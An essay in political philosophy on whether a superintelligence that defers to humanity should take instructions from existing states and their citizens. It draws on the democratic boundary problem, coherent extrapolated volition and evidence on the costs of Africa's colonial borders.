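# States and Their Citizens as the Default Constituencies for a Superintelligence

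## Who gives instructions to an AI that defers to humanity

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. One proposal is that such a system should defer to humanity, acting on what people have collectively chosen even where its own judgement of what is best differs. To do so, the system needs a way to find out what people have chosen, which raises the questions of whom to ask and whether to count the answers person by person or group by group.

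An AI that defers to humanity could take instructions from existing states and the citizens they recognise. Almost everyone already accepts these states' borders, though they are largely accidents of history, and governments already keep lists of people and run polls. Nobody seems to have defended this proposal for a superintelligence at any length. A defence could draw on democratic theory, where philosophers have argued for decades over who belongs in an electorate, and on writing about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals), where the question has come up mostly in passing.

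Writers on alignment sometimes use the word "humanity" as if it already specified a procedure for instructing an AI. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) frames alignment as a relation between the future of the universe and "the will of humanity", and gives the United Nations as an example of a system that aims at the whole of that will. But the UN's members are states, and India and Tuvalu each have one vote in its General Assembly. An AI that took instructions from the Assembly and an AI that polled every adult on earth could get quite different orders, and both could claim to be following humanity.

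*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes approaches in which stakeholders, such as all the people an AI's constraints affect, decide what those constraints should be, instead of leaving the decision to experts in ethics. If anyone could show which constraints were correct, that would be enough to justify imposing them. Since reasonable people disagree and nobody can show this, the justification has to be political instead of theoretical, namely that the people who live with the constraints had a say in them. Anyone left out of the decision has therefore been given neither kind of justification.

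### The boundary problem

Democratic theorists call the people who may take part in a collective decision the demos. The boundary problem is that no one can choose a demos democratically unless some demos has already been chosen.

Suppose two villages share a river. Upstream has 100 adults and wants a dam; Downstream has 140. Before the vote on the dam, someone asks whether Downstream should have a say in it. If only Upstream votes on that question, the answer is no, by 70 to 30. If both villages vote, and everyone in Downstream wants a say, the answer is yes, by 170 to 70. Each electorate endorses itself, and a third vote to choose between them would need an electorate too. If people voted as before, the result would again depend on who could vote.

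In general form the argument runs as follows:

1. A vote needs a rule about who may take part.
2. For that rule to be democratic, some group must vote on it.
3. That group needs a membership rule of its own, and for this rule to be democratic, some further group must vote on it.
4. So either the series never ends, or it ends with a group that no vote selected.

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people". Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983 and thought it insoluble within democratic theory. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes his verdict that it is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, concludes that a bounded democracy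 apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down".

The regress does no harm when every plausible electorate would give the same answer. If 60 of Upstream's adults had been willing to let Downstream vote, both electorates would have agreed and nobody would have needed to choose between them. In real disputes, plausible electorates often disagree. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum there, or in the United Kingdom as a whole, could endorse the union with Britain. An old-style Unionist and an Irish nationalist may both be dedicated democrats, but the Unionist would call the result democratic and the nationalist would be unconvinced, because the boundary of the electorate is what is in dispute.

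In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter said that each people should define itself. Song reports Dahl's reply that, on this view, Britain was arguably already a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. If that is absurd, then some ways of drawing up an electorate are better than others, and the reasons for preferring one must come from something other than a vote.

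Whelan's critics argue roughly this way. Arrhenius separates democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal, and holds that the list of voters should come from whatever ideal led people to adopt the method, rather than from the method itself. Song argues similarly that the circle is vicious only for those who take democracy to be pure procedure, and that the values behind the procedure, above all political equality, can guide the choice of a demos. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle can settle the question. A donor picks the charity and a lecturer sets the exam for different reasons, and who should make a political decision likewise depends on the values and circumstances of the case. These replies seem right as far as they go, since the regress shows that a vote cannot pick the first electorate but leaves open whether an argument can.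 But people disagree about the arguments too, so whoever sets up a deferring superintelligence must still start it with some group that not everyone chose. One response, which Miller calls conservative, is to start with existing states.

The regress also appears in current work on AI. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective input at every stage of building an AI system, from deciding whether to build it to choosing data and training objectives. They observe that different groups of stakeholders may deserve different weights at different stages, and they want people to settle those weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would then have to choose the council's members, which raises the same question of who should have a say.

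### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller thinks most writers on the boundary problem have looked at only one part of it, when the domain, constituency and scope of a decision need settling together. The domain is where and to whom the decision applies. The constituency is the people who may take part in making it. The scope is the range of issues they may decide. Oxford City Council can decide how to collect rubbish in the city, but it cannot decide about health services there. That limit on its scope is not obviously undemocratic, even though the constituency and domain are the same for both issues.

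Ideally, a group of people decides matters that are properly its own, for the area that it alone inhabits. Miller points out that when the group, the matters and the area do not match, there is more than one way to fix the problem. If a town's decision harms its neighbours, one can give the neighbours a vote, exempt them from the decision, or take the issue off the town's agenda.

The distinction matters for a superintelligence because it is easy to mistake a conclusion about one variable for a conclusion about another. A system that could act anywhere potentially has the whole world as its domain, which is a reason to look for a worldwide constituency but not to give that constituency unlimited scope. The designers could have the system follow a global vote on the composition of the atmosphere and ignore one on Oxford's rubbish. The proposal to use states primarily concerns the constituency,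 so its defenders would still have to say which questions the states or their citizens may decide.

Two principles dominate the debate over constituencies, and Dahl gave an early formulation of each. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. Under the all-subjected principle, the demos should include all adults bound by the association's decisions. The designers could use either principle to decide whom to include, but not to decide whether to count those people individually or in groups. Someone who accepts that every adult on earth belongs in the constituency can therefore still argue for or against sorting them by state.

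Sorting people by state requires defining a state and distinguishing its nationals, citizens, and residents. In a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), the political theorist Robert Goodin cites the usual legal definition from the Montevideo Convention, under which a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A national is a person who belongs to a state under that state's law. A citizen is a full member, normally with the right to vote on reaching adulthood. Most nationals are citizens, but people born in American Samoa, for example, are nationals of the United States without automatically being its citizens. A resident is anyone who lives in the territory, regardless of nationality.

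Most people are citizens, nationals and residents of the same state, but millions are not. An engineer with a Kenyan passport who has lived in Toronto for fifteen years would count among Kenya's people by citizenship and among Canada's by residence. Song notes that, on the principles just described, citizenship is both too wide and too narrow a test, because it includes expatriates whom the state's policies no longer affect and excludes long-settled foreigners who live under its laws. A proposal to use states therefore also needs a rule for whom each state should ask.

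### Individuals or states

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, comes closest to posing the problem. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers having people vote on the principles that an AI should follow, and gives several reasons for doing so. Groups that vote may make better decisions. Under majority rule, more people live by rules they have endorsed. Giving each person one vote expresses equality. A vote can also confer legitimacy, which shows that people have actively endorsed a principle and not merely that it is justifiable. Technologies that make decisions at a national or international scale may need this legitimacy. Gabriel then asks who should be represented, "is it individuals or states", and how. He warns that the paradoxes of voting theory may recur here, with the prospect of a regress. He suggests that people could compare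 the proposals through democratic discussion, but leaves the question open.

The arguments from autonomy and equality are about people, so they support a vote among states only to the extent that a state's vote reflects what its people want. A defender of states who uses Gabriel's case for voting has to show that states vote as their people want.

The best-known proposal on the other side does without states. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were, and should then act where those wishes agree. It would work out these wishes by modelling each person's mind. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a firm preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a muddled one of 60 per cent. The starting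 rule would not include borders, so in Yudkowsky's example it would not specify whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine. The programmers would get no larger a vote than anyone else.

A system that extrapolates people's wishes would act on its own prediction of what they would choose under better conditions, whereas a deferring system, in the sense used above, acts on what they do choose. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over only once people have grown wise enough for it. Extrapolation doesn't need a census or a ballot, but it does need a theory of how to improve a person's wishes without replacing them. People outside the project would also find the result very hard to check, though they could check a count of ballots.

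The proposal also faces the boundary problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, starts from all humans now alive, with equal weight, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out the dead, other mammals and future people. Part of the reason is that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without negotiating because it stands out. A reader's comment on the page disputes this and suggests alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence, counting everyone who has ever lived, or counting those who will live later. The argument for states also appeals to what people already accept, so it is open to the same kind of challenge.

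Yudkowsky answers the regress by letting the first electorate revise the electorate. People alive today could decide, for example, to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. They could also shrink the electorate, and Yudkowsky grants that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20. The choice of starting group therefore matters a great deal. Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the programmers are the ones who make it.

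### Three ways of using states

Gabriel's choice between individuals and states is too coarse for what follows, because states could have at least three different roles.

With *governments as principals*, the superintelligence takes instructions from the governments of states, much as an international organisation does. Citizens matter only through whatever influence they have over their own government. With *citizenries as blocs*, each state's citizens vote, and the result counts as a single vote, which may be weighted by the state's size. With *states as registers*, each state only lists its people and collects their votes, which are then counted together worldwide, regardless of which state they came from.

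In a hypothetical world of three states, the question is whether the superintelligence should cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Each government and each bloc has one vote, and a simple majority decides.

| State | Citizens voting yes | Citizens voting no | Result among citizens | Government's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 80 million | 20 million | Yes | Yes |
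| Borland | 12 million | 18 million | No | No |
| Corvia | 9 million | 11 million | No | Yes |
| World | 101 million | 49 million | | |

The governments vote yes by two to one, the blocs vote no by two to one, and the worldwide count is yes by 101 million to 49 million. The governments agree with the worldwide count only because Corvia's government went against its own voters. If it had followed them, the governments would have voted no while two-thirds of the world's voters wanted yes.

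Suppose a border moves so that 3 million of Arden's yes-voters become citizens of Corvia, and nobody changes their opinion. Corvia's citizens now favour the plan by 12 million to 11 million, and the blocs swing from no to yes, although the worldwide count is the same. If borders are accidents of history, the bloc version lets those accidents decide close questions. The register version avoids this, provided that every person appears on exactly one list. The government version depends on who holds office in each capital, so a redrawn border matters only if it changes that.

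An argument for or against "using states" may therefore hold for one version but not the others. People know which state they belong to, and this is a fair reason to let states keep the register. It is a weaker reason to let Corvia's 11 million no-voters cancel out Arden's 80 million yes-voters, and a still weaker reason to let Corvia's government speak for its citizens.

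## The case for keeping the borders that exist

Someone who wants a superintelligence to start with existing states need not think that their borders are good ones. The argument goes like this:

1. Every way of drawing the demos is partly arbitrary.
2. Redrawing the existing borders would therefore only replace one arbitrary arrangement with another.
3. Almost everyone accepts the existing borders, and governments already administer the populations inside them.
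4. A superintelligence that defers to humanity needs some workable group to start with.
5. So it should start with existing states and their citizens.

The claims that borders are arbitrary come from democratic theory. Miller describes a conservative response to the boundary problem, in which people should keep their existing nation-states while admitting that the borders could easily have ended up elsewhere. He rejects this response even for ordinary democracies, and he does not consider extending it to a superintelligence.

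He is also dissatisfied with the radical alternative, which keeps a democracy's membership always open to challenge, especially from the people it excludes. A democracy seems to need a fairly stable membership to make coherent decisions over time, and endless dispute about who belongs would put that at risk. The conservative can use this point, but it supports stable borders in general rather than the present ones, since a new border can be as stable as an old one once people stop fighting over it.

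### Whether redrawing can improve a border

No vote can select the first electorate, but some electorates are better than others, as Dahl's example of eighteenth-century Britain suggests. Some borders may also be better than others, in which case redrawing them could be worthwhile.

Miller objects that people have redrawn boundaries in the past in ways that helped democracy, and he sees no reason to think this process has ended. Typically, the old boundary enclosed populations that found it hard to make decisions together as one people. A new boundary, either between the units of a federation or between separate states, then allowed well-functioning democracies to form.

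Miller gives no examples at this point, but the former Yugoslavia offers some evidence on the related matter of violence. *Good Fences*, a study of boundaries and peaceful coexistence, uses a model that predicts where violence is likely from where different population groups live, and compares the predictions with reported violence. Across the whole former federation, the correlation is 0.85 when the model includes political borders and 0.72 when it doesn't. The drop occurs mainly because the model without borders predicts violence along Slovenia's border with Croatia and Macedonia's borders with Serbia and Kosovo, areas that stayed peaceful. In Croatia, Bosnia and Serbia, including political borders made little difference to the predictions, which *Good Fences* attributes to a poor match between those borders and the population groups.

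This is some evidence that a well-placed border can do good that a badly placed one cannot. But it comes from a single federation, and a model's better fit to the data does not prove that the borders kept the peace. The example is also less of a problem for the conservative than it looks. When Slovenia and Macedonia became independent, they kept the borders they had as Yugoslav republics, and only the status of those borders changed.

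It is therefore too strong to say that redrawing borders merely replaces one arbitrary map with another, but the people setting up a superintelligence are still badly placed to do it. They would have to decide, for instance, whether Catalans should form a constituency separate from other Spaniards. Some answers may well be better than others, but a few engineers and their advisers have no obvious authority to choose among them. Using the existing map is also a choice they would have to answer for, but it does not require them to take a side in every territorial dispute.

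### Equality and solidarity inside the state

Song argues for preferring states on the basis of political equality, which Song takes to be part of what democracy is, and denies favouring them just because they already exist. Citizens need equal rights to vote, speak, assemble and worship. They also need a real chance to use those rights, which depends on money, access to information, and the time and motivation to take part.

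Rights of this kind need an institution to secure them. Without a state, people disagree about what rights they have, and some ignore the rights of others even when everyone agrees what they are. The modern state makes laws that define the rights, enforces them, and has courts to settle disputes. Other institutions might have done this, but states are the ones that do, which Song calls a "historically contingent but morally relevant fact".

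Equality also needs solidarity, which for Song means that people give some weight to each other's interests for their own sake. Citizens who give up a strongly held position to reach an agreement have to trust that others will do the same another time. Better-off citizens have to be willing to pay for medical care, housing subsidies and other support that poorer citizens need to take part in politics. Song thinks such trust grows most easily among people who share lasting institutions. A fixed membership also helps representatives know in advance whom they must answer to.

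Miller reaches a similar conclusion by asking how people can have equal influence under majority rule. They usually can't on a single decision, but they can over a series of decisions, provided that alliances shift. In a country with three groups of equal size, the first and second groups might win a vote on roads, the first and third a vote on schools, and the second and third a vote on taxes, so each group wins twice and loses once. If the first two groups always vote together, the third loses all three votes, even though everyone has the same right to vote.

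For the sake of equality, a border should enclose people whose interests overlap enough that alliances keep shifting. Solidarity also helps, because it encourages citizens to obey laws they voted against and makes majorities reluctant to impose policies that a minority could not live with. Miller thinks existing states will often meet this standard, because people's interests are most closely connected within them. History settled where the border runs, but "all the normative work" comes from the fact that the people inside it can now live together as political equals. Where they cannot, as in a country with a permanently dominant cultural majority, the same reasoning favours a new border. Song likewise allows, in a note, that there may be good arguments for changing borders to correct historical injustice or to help persistent minorities.

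The strength of the case for existing borders depends partly on where solidarity comes from, which theorists disagree about. Some think almost any group can develop it by cooperating politically for long enough. If so, most borders will become good ones as long as people leave them alone, which is a strong reason for patience. Others think a group needs a shared identity, such as a common culture, before it starts. In that case, some borders will go on failing however long they last. Miller suggests that the answer may depend on how much we expect of democracy, since citizens will need more prior solidarity if we want them to decide more by deliberation.

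Song and Miller's arguments apply well to a country whose citizens debate freely and take turns winning, but give little support to a state that secures neither condition, however settled its borders are. These arguments alone therefore cannot justify a proposal to start with *all* existing states.

When applied to a superintelligence, the arguments for existing borders also seem to support deliberating within states more than counting votes by state. People who share newspapers, parties and courts are in a good position to work out together what they want from an AI. That is a reason to hold the discussion state by state, but it leaves open whether the votes that follow should be added up by state or across the whole world.

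### Acceptance as a way to coordinate

Defenders of states can still point out that people accept the existing borders. Acceptance can help in two easily confused ways. It can give parties something to agree on when each would have preferred something else, and it can be a sign that an arrangement is fair to the people who live under it.

Suppose Arden and Borland both claim a valley and must agree on which of them will poll its inhabitants on behalf of a superintelligence. Each government values polling the valley itself at 3 and letting the other do it at 2. If they fail to agree, the process stalls and both get 0. Either answer is stable once both sides expect it, because the government that gives way gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by holding out. Since Arden already administers the valley, leaving the polling to Arden is the obvious answer, and Borland has good reason to accept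 it.

This reasoning does not depend on how Arden came to hold the valley. If Arden had seized it forty years ago and expelled half the population, the numbers and the outcome would be the same. The calculation leaves out the inhabitants entirely. A border can therefore be an excellent point to coordinate on and still have very little moral justification.

Keeping existing borders has some value for coordination. A contest over who gets to instruct a superintelligence could be dangerous, and parties that already recognise the same borders have one less thing to fight about. But this benefit depends mostly on whether those with the power to disrupt the process, often governments, accept the borders. To show that a border is also just, a defender would need to know whether the people on either side accept it and whether they could have refused.

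People might converge on "everyone alive" instead of states, and Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition treats that as the option that stands out. The two answers conflict if each state casts its own vote, but they are compatible if states only keep the lists of people, since counting everyone alive would require lists and governments already hold most of them. Any proposal needs a workable starting point, so this need favours states only to the extent that the alternatives are harder to run or agree on.

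### Africa's decision to keep the colonial borders

African governments faced a version of this choice when the colonial powers left. In international law, the principle of *uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess") gives a newly independent state the borders its territory had before independence. Some of those borders had odd origins. *Artificial States* (Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski, 2006) describes a line that the British drew through Kakwa land to halt the spread of sleeping sickness. It remained the border between Sudan and Uganda long after people had forgotten the reason for it.

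In 1958 the All Africa Peoples Conference, a non-governmental assembly of party and trade union leaders, rejected the colonial boundaries and called for them to be readjusted, according to a passing discussion in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Heads of state took the opposite view in Cairo in July 1964. In the Organisation of African Unity's *AHG/Res. 16(I) Border Disputes Among African States* (1964), they described border problems as a grave and permanent source of dissension and the borders at independence as "a tangible reality", and they pledged to respect those borders. African leaders reconsidered the question in 2002, when the African Union replaced the organisation, and again kept the borders.

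This is nearly the conservative response in practice. The leaders could accept the borders without thinking that Europeans had drawn them well, as long as they thought reopening them would be worse. *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2011) reports that only Somalia and Morocco refused the colonial borders, while Ghana and Togo objected to a line that divides the Ewe people.

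The new leaders wanted stability, but they also feared that realignment would threaten their own positions, and the departing Europeans wanted to protect the special rights and corporate deals they had in their former colonies. Alesina and colleagues similarly argue that the new rulers had no incentive to change the system because they were its main beneficiaries. The people whom the borders divided had much less say. When a defender of states points out that Africa accepted its borders, a critic can object that it was mainly the rulers who accepted them.

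Agreeing to keep a border is also easier than agreeing where it is. In the 1980s the organisation reaffirmed the Cairo decision in *CM/Res.1069 (XLIV) Resolution on Peace and Security in Africa*, while still encouraging its members to negotiate over their common borders and mark them with beacons. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou blame imprecise colonial treaties for some of the wars that followed independence. Tanzania and Uganda fought over the Kagera region in 1978, and Burkina Faso and Mali fought over the Agacher strip in 1985.

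Burkina Faso and Mali took their border dispute to the International Court of Justice, and a chamber of the court fixed the line in 1986. Both countries had been French colonies, so the judges tried to establish where their boundary had run at independence, following *uti possidetis*, the principle that new states keep the boundaries they inherit. The judges acknowledged that this principle seems at first sight to conflict with the right of peoples to self-determination, but defended it as a way to spare new states from wars over their frontiers. That is a reason to have a settled line, and it would apply equally well to a line in a slightly different place.

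Under the principle, existing borders hold until neighbours agree to change them. A superintelligence could treat states in much the same way, consulting the ones that exist and adjusting when they change.

### What arbitrary borders have cost

The African decision may have prevented wars that nobody can now count. It also preserved borders whose effects researchers have tried to measure.

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou laid modern borders over George Peter Murdock's 1959 map of where African ethnic groups lived around the time of colonisation. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland lay across a border from the rest. By this measure, 229 of 825 groups were split. The Maasai, for example, have 62 per cent of their historical land in Kenya and 38 per cent in Tanzania.

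Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked whether split groups had differed from the others before the borders were drawn, since earlier poverty or conflict could be mistaken for an effect of the borders. Split groups had larger homelands and were somewhat more likely to live by a large lake, but otherwise the groups looked similar in farmland quality, malaria, oil and diamonds, exposure to the slave trade, and earlier wars. This supports the common view that the borders split ethnic groups more or less by accident.

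They then compared homelands within the same country, using a database of political violence in Africa between 1997 and 2013 that included 64,650 incidents with usable locations. In their main estimates, the homelands of split groups had about 57 per cent more violent incidents, though they give a figure of roughly 40 per cent in their introduction. These homelands were also seven or eight percentage points more likely to have had any violence at all. The results were similar when they compared only homelands near a national border, so the difference is not just due to border regions being more violent. Homelands with many split neighbours also had more violence, whether or not they were split themselves.

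The costs were political and economic as well as military. National governments were about seven percentage points more likely to discriminate politically against split groups. In surveys of more than 85,000 households in 20 countries, members of these groups owned less and had less education than other people in the same country, even when they lived outside their ancestral homeland.

Gambia cuts southern Senegal's Casamance region off from most of the country, and the border with Guinea-Bissau divides the Diola and Banyun peoples. Their homelands hold about 6 per cent of Senegal's population but had 239 of its 565 recorded incidents. The separatist movement there received support from Guinea-Bissau and Gambia, where the Diola have considerable influence. More generally, members of a split group can find shelter and weapons among their own people across the border. Neighbouring governments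 can also use them, which gives their own government a pretext to treat them worse.

In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) seriously challenge the view that Africa's borders are generally arbitrary. They used treaties and diplomatic records to trace the history of all 107 borders between pairs of African territories, and found that older political frontiers directly affected 66 of them, or 62 per cent. European powers had agreed that whoever signed a recognised treaty with an African ruler gained all of that ruler's territory, so they had a reason to find out where it ended. African rulers knew more about that than the Europeans did. Rivers and lakes were the main feature of 63 per cent of the borders, and straight lines of only 37 per cent. The borders also took much longer to settle than the familiar story about the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 suggests,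 and only 7 per cent had their final form by 1887.

Paine and colleagues agree that the borders split many ethnic groups. But they argue that Murdock's map is poorly suited to showing that borders were drawn haphazardly, because it records ethnic groups and not the states that existed before colonisation. If Europeans tended to follow the edges of old kingdoms, the groups that lived there may have differed from others in ways that still affect conflict. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked whether split groups lived closer to large precolonial kingdoms and found no pattern. Paine and colleagues built a new and more detailed map of precolonial states and found that borders tend to follow the frontiers of those states rather than cut through their territory. The estimated harm from splitting a group still looks plausible, but there is now less reason to assume that borders fell at random.

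This finding partly supports the defender of states. A border that follows the western limits of the old Rwandan kingdom has a historical basis beyond a colonial official's decision. The African Economic History Network's *African Borders* argues that many colonial states were artificial, in that they had not existed before, but that the borders between them were not. However, the finding also counts against the idea that all borders are equally arbitrary, which the conservative response needed to dismiss redrawing.

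Alesina and colleagues looked for costs across the whole world, with two measures of how artificial a state is. One is the share of a country's people who belong to a group that also lives in a neighbouring country. The other is the straightness of its land borders, on the theory that outsiders with a map tend to draw straight lines. To measure straightness they covered each border with grids of different sizes and counted the boxes that it crossed, fitting the equation

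ln(number of boxes) = *a* − *b* × ln(size of boxes).

When the boxes are half the size, a straight line crosses twice as many of them, so *b* is 1. A line so crooked that it fills the page crosses four times as many, so *b* is 2. Real borders have values close to 1, such as 1.0429 for France and 1.0245 for Sudan.

Among the 117 countries with measures of both split groups and straight borders, those with more people in split groups had lower income per head in 2002, even after allowing for ethnic diversity, climate, continent and experience of statehood. The link between straight borders and income was weaker, and it disappeared after allowing for differences between continents. The straight-border measure is also rough, since it counts the United States and Canada as fairly artificial. These are correlations, and former colonies tended to score as more artificial on both measures, so some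 of the poverty may come from other things that colonisers did. The African study is better evidence because it compares groups within the same country.

The two studies show that keeping a bad border does harm, and that some groups suffer much more of it than others. They don't show that redrawing the borders would have done less harm, because they only compare places under the borders that exist. Neither could measure what would have happened if African states had reopened the question of their borders in 1964.

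The harm that existing borders do to divided peoples comes mostly from what states do inside their territory, with their armies, police and budgets. A superintelligence that only used states to collect votes would not add to it directly. But splitting a group could still reduce its influence, depending on how the votes are counted. Suppose two states have 20 million voters each, the majority in each state decides that state's vote, and a people of 12 million is split evenly between them. If they all vote the same way and everyone else votes against them, they lose by 14 million to 6 million in both states. If the border moved so that all 12 million lived in one state, and the two states stayed the same size, they would win there by 12 million to 8 million and decide one of the two state votes. A worldwide count of individuals would give them 12 million votes in either case.

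If governments instruct the AI directly, a government that discriminates at home against a group split by a border would also speak for that group to the superintelligence. The evidence on arbitrary borders is therefore weakest as an objection to using states as registers, and considerably stronger as an objection to giving a state or its government its own vote.

### A default that people can revise

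The argument establishes at most that states are a reasonable place to start. Whoever wants a different constituency has the burden of offering one that is fairer and that enough people would accept. The argument does not make the present borders permanent, and it falls well short of justifying a superintelligence that refused to recognise later changes. People have often rearranged states, and Alesina and colleagues expect many straight borders to become more crooked as people keep doing so.

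The difficulty is deciding who may ask for a revision. *Uti possidetis* leaves this to the states concerned, but the governments that would have to agree often benefit from the existing line. A group like the Ewe could wait a long time for both of its governments to take up its case. Such a group might instead try to use Miller's test to show that the present border leaves it on the losing side in one decision after another, with no prospect of new allies. Someone would still have to judge the claim, and choosing that judge raises the boundary problem again on a smaller scale. In the meantime, the superintelligence would keep using the existing constituency.

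## Whether the case holds for decisions that bind everyone

Song and Miller explain why the people inside a border should govern the territory inside it. But a superintelligence that spread particles through the upper atmosphere, or stopped every laboratory on earth from making a certain virus, would affect everyone. The main objection to starting with states is that a good reason for letting Kenyans run Kenya may not be a good reason for treating Kenya as a unit in a decision about the whole planet.

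In Miller's terms, the constituency and the domain no longer match. Kenyans who vote on Kenyan schools are roughly the people who live with the decision, but if they vote on the atmosphere, the constituency is one country and the domain is the world. Nobody can confine the particles to the sky above the countries that wanted them, so the choice is between asking everyone and leaving the atmosphere alone.

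A defender of states can correctly reply that Kenya would not decide alone, and that all states together contain nearly everyone, so their combined constituency matches a worldwide domain. But the original justification for dividing that constituency into states no longer applies. The trust and shifting alliances that Song and Miller hope to find among Kenyans would not make Kenya's vote any fairer to Peruvians. To justify counting by state on global questions, a defender would have to show that *states* trust one another and form shifting alliances, which neither Song nor Miller tries to do.

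Grouping people by state might still protect some minorities that would be outvoted in a worldwide count. Miller points out that giving an affected minority the vote may change nothing, or may even make the majority less sympathetic to them. Suppose a plan would flood the homes of 20 million islanders. They would be about a third of one per cent of the world's adults, but if they made up twelve states, they would have about 6 per cent of the votes in a body where 193 states have one vote each. However, this would not help 20 million people on the coast of a single large country.

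### Abizadeh's unbounded demos

Some theorists think that democracy points towards a worldwide constituency even without a superintelligence. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues this from the case of immigration control:

1. Power that coerces people is democratically legitimate only if those people can take part, as free equals, in justifying it.
2. A state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
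3. So the state owes foreigners as well as citizens a say in how it controls its border.

The first premise rests on the value of personal autonomy. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Abizadeh holds that an autonomous person needs certain mental capacities, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always reduces independence, even when it leaves people with plenty of good options. A slave with a kind master and no wish to leave is still under threat of punishment for leaving. Some liberals would be satisfied with a law that could in principle be justified to everyone it coerces, but Abizadeh's democrat wants those people to actually take part. Even a just law therefore lacks democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat decrees it.

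Abizadeh argues that a democracy owes this justification to outsiders as well as to its own members, because drawing a boundary exercises power over the people it leaves out. A theory that requires rulers to justify their power to everyone under it cannot begin by excluding some of those people. The boundary problem adds to the difficulty, because the members cannot have chosen the boundary that made them members. Abizadeh concludes that the demos is "in principle unbounded". In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Abizadeh adds that theories that assume a bounded people before politics begins end up relying on shared culture, and eventually on ancestry, to determine who belongs.

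Abizadeh accepts that no organised global demos exists, and offers the idea of one as a standard for criticising institutions. States could keep their borders, and citizens might have more say over those borders than foreigners do, but the authority to control them would have to come from institutions in which everyone had a voice. Abizadeh doesn't want those institutions to decide by a simple majority of the world's population, since people have different amounts at stake.

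Critics have attacked every part of the argument. James, in *Legitimidade democrática e fronteiras coercivamente impostas*, disputes the commitment to autonomy, the claim that coercion needs democratic approval, and the claim that border laws coerce all foreigners. Abizadeh holds that US border laws coerce even a Zambian who has never thought of moving there. Miller thinks that subjection gives a person a claim to take part only if it actually shapes that person's life. Nili (2017), in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, argues that Abizadeh's reasoning proves too much. On that reasoning, if imposing a border on outsiders denies their equality, the state's whole legal system loses its egalitarian credentials, and with them its general claim to its own citizens' obedience.

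These objections are much weaker when the argument is about a superintelligence. If the system stopped a Zambian laboratory from making a virus, it would be coercing people there even in Miller's narrower sense. Someone could therefore reject Abizadeh's view of immigration and still think that everyone should have a say in what such a system does. Even then, states could serve as a way to organise a worldwide constituency, since Abizadeh allows for representatives and federal arrangements.

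### Size, stability and accountability

Song has two main objections to an unbounded demos, and they differ in strength when a decision binds everyone. The objection from stability is that each decision affects or coerces a different set of people, so each would need a new electorate. People would spend much of their time arguing about who should vote. Theuns (2021), in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, adds that the law would become unmanageable. Two neighbours might live under different rules on many subjects, and neither could easily tell which rules they shared. Somebody would also have to decide who qualified for each electorate, which brings back the boundary problem.

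Decisions that bind everyone always have the same electorate, and Theuns grants that a global demos would avoid the difficulties of a changing electorate. The objection from stability therefore counts against assembling a new electorate for each regional question, but not against a worldwide electorate for global questions.

Song's objection about size is more serious. Song cites studies in which very small countries, such as Malta, have the highest turnout, perhaps because voters there think their vote is more likely to matter. Other research finds that larger countries score better on some indexes of democracy. Song replies that one of these indexes rates Switzerland as fully democratic in the 1840s, a century before Swiss women could vote, so it is a poor measure of political equality. Song also doubts that a worldwide electorate could develop enough solidarity, or that its members could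 get the information they need.

This reflects a fear of world government. Song quotes Immanuel Kant's warning that a single power ruling all nations would become "a soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Such a government would have more means of coercion than any state has now, and it might force the world's cultures to become alike. A superintelligence with worldwide authority would pose many of the same dangers. Sorting its electorate by state would do little to reduce them, because people who disliked its decisions would have nowhere else to go, however it counted their votes. The fear of world government is mainly a reason to let the system decide only a few things.

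Theuns thinks the main problem with global democracy is accountability. Rulers are accountable only if they have to inform people of their decisions and then explain and justify those decisions. Every citizen also needs adequate access to that information, and Theuns doubts that a global government could provide it. The government could try to send each piece of information only to the people it concerns, but someone would have to decide who those people are.

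Theuns's alternative, pluralist democracy, starts from history. Democrats demanded a say for populations that kings and other autocrats already ruled, rather than creating a demos from nothing. The resulting democracies are legitimate compared with what they replaced, even though no vote ever approved their borders. This defends existing states better than the claim that all borders are equally arbitrary, because it explains why these particular groups have a claim to govern themselves, namely that the same institutions already ruled each group's members.

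For a superintelligence, however, the defence seems to be an argument against counting by state. Theuns would include everyone who is permanently subject to a government's laws. If a superintelligence enforced decisions everywhere, everyone would be permanently subject to it, and a pluralist democrat should want them all to have an equal stake in those decisions. By the comparative standard, taking instructions from a vote among states would be better than taking them from one company's executives. A worldwide count might be better still, provided that people could hold the system to account.

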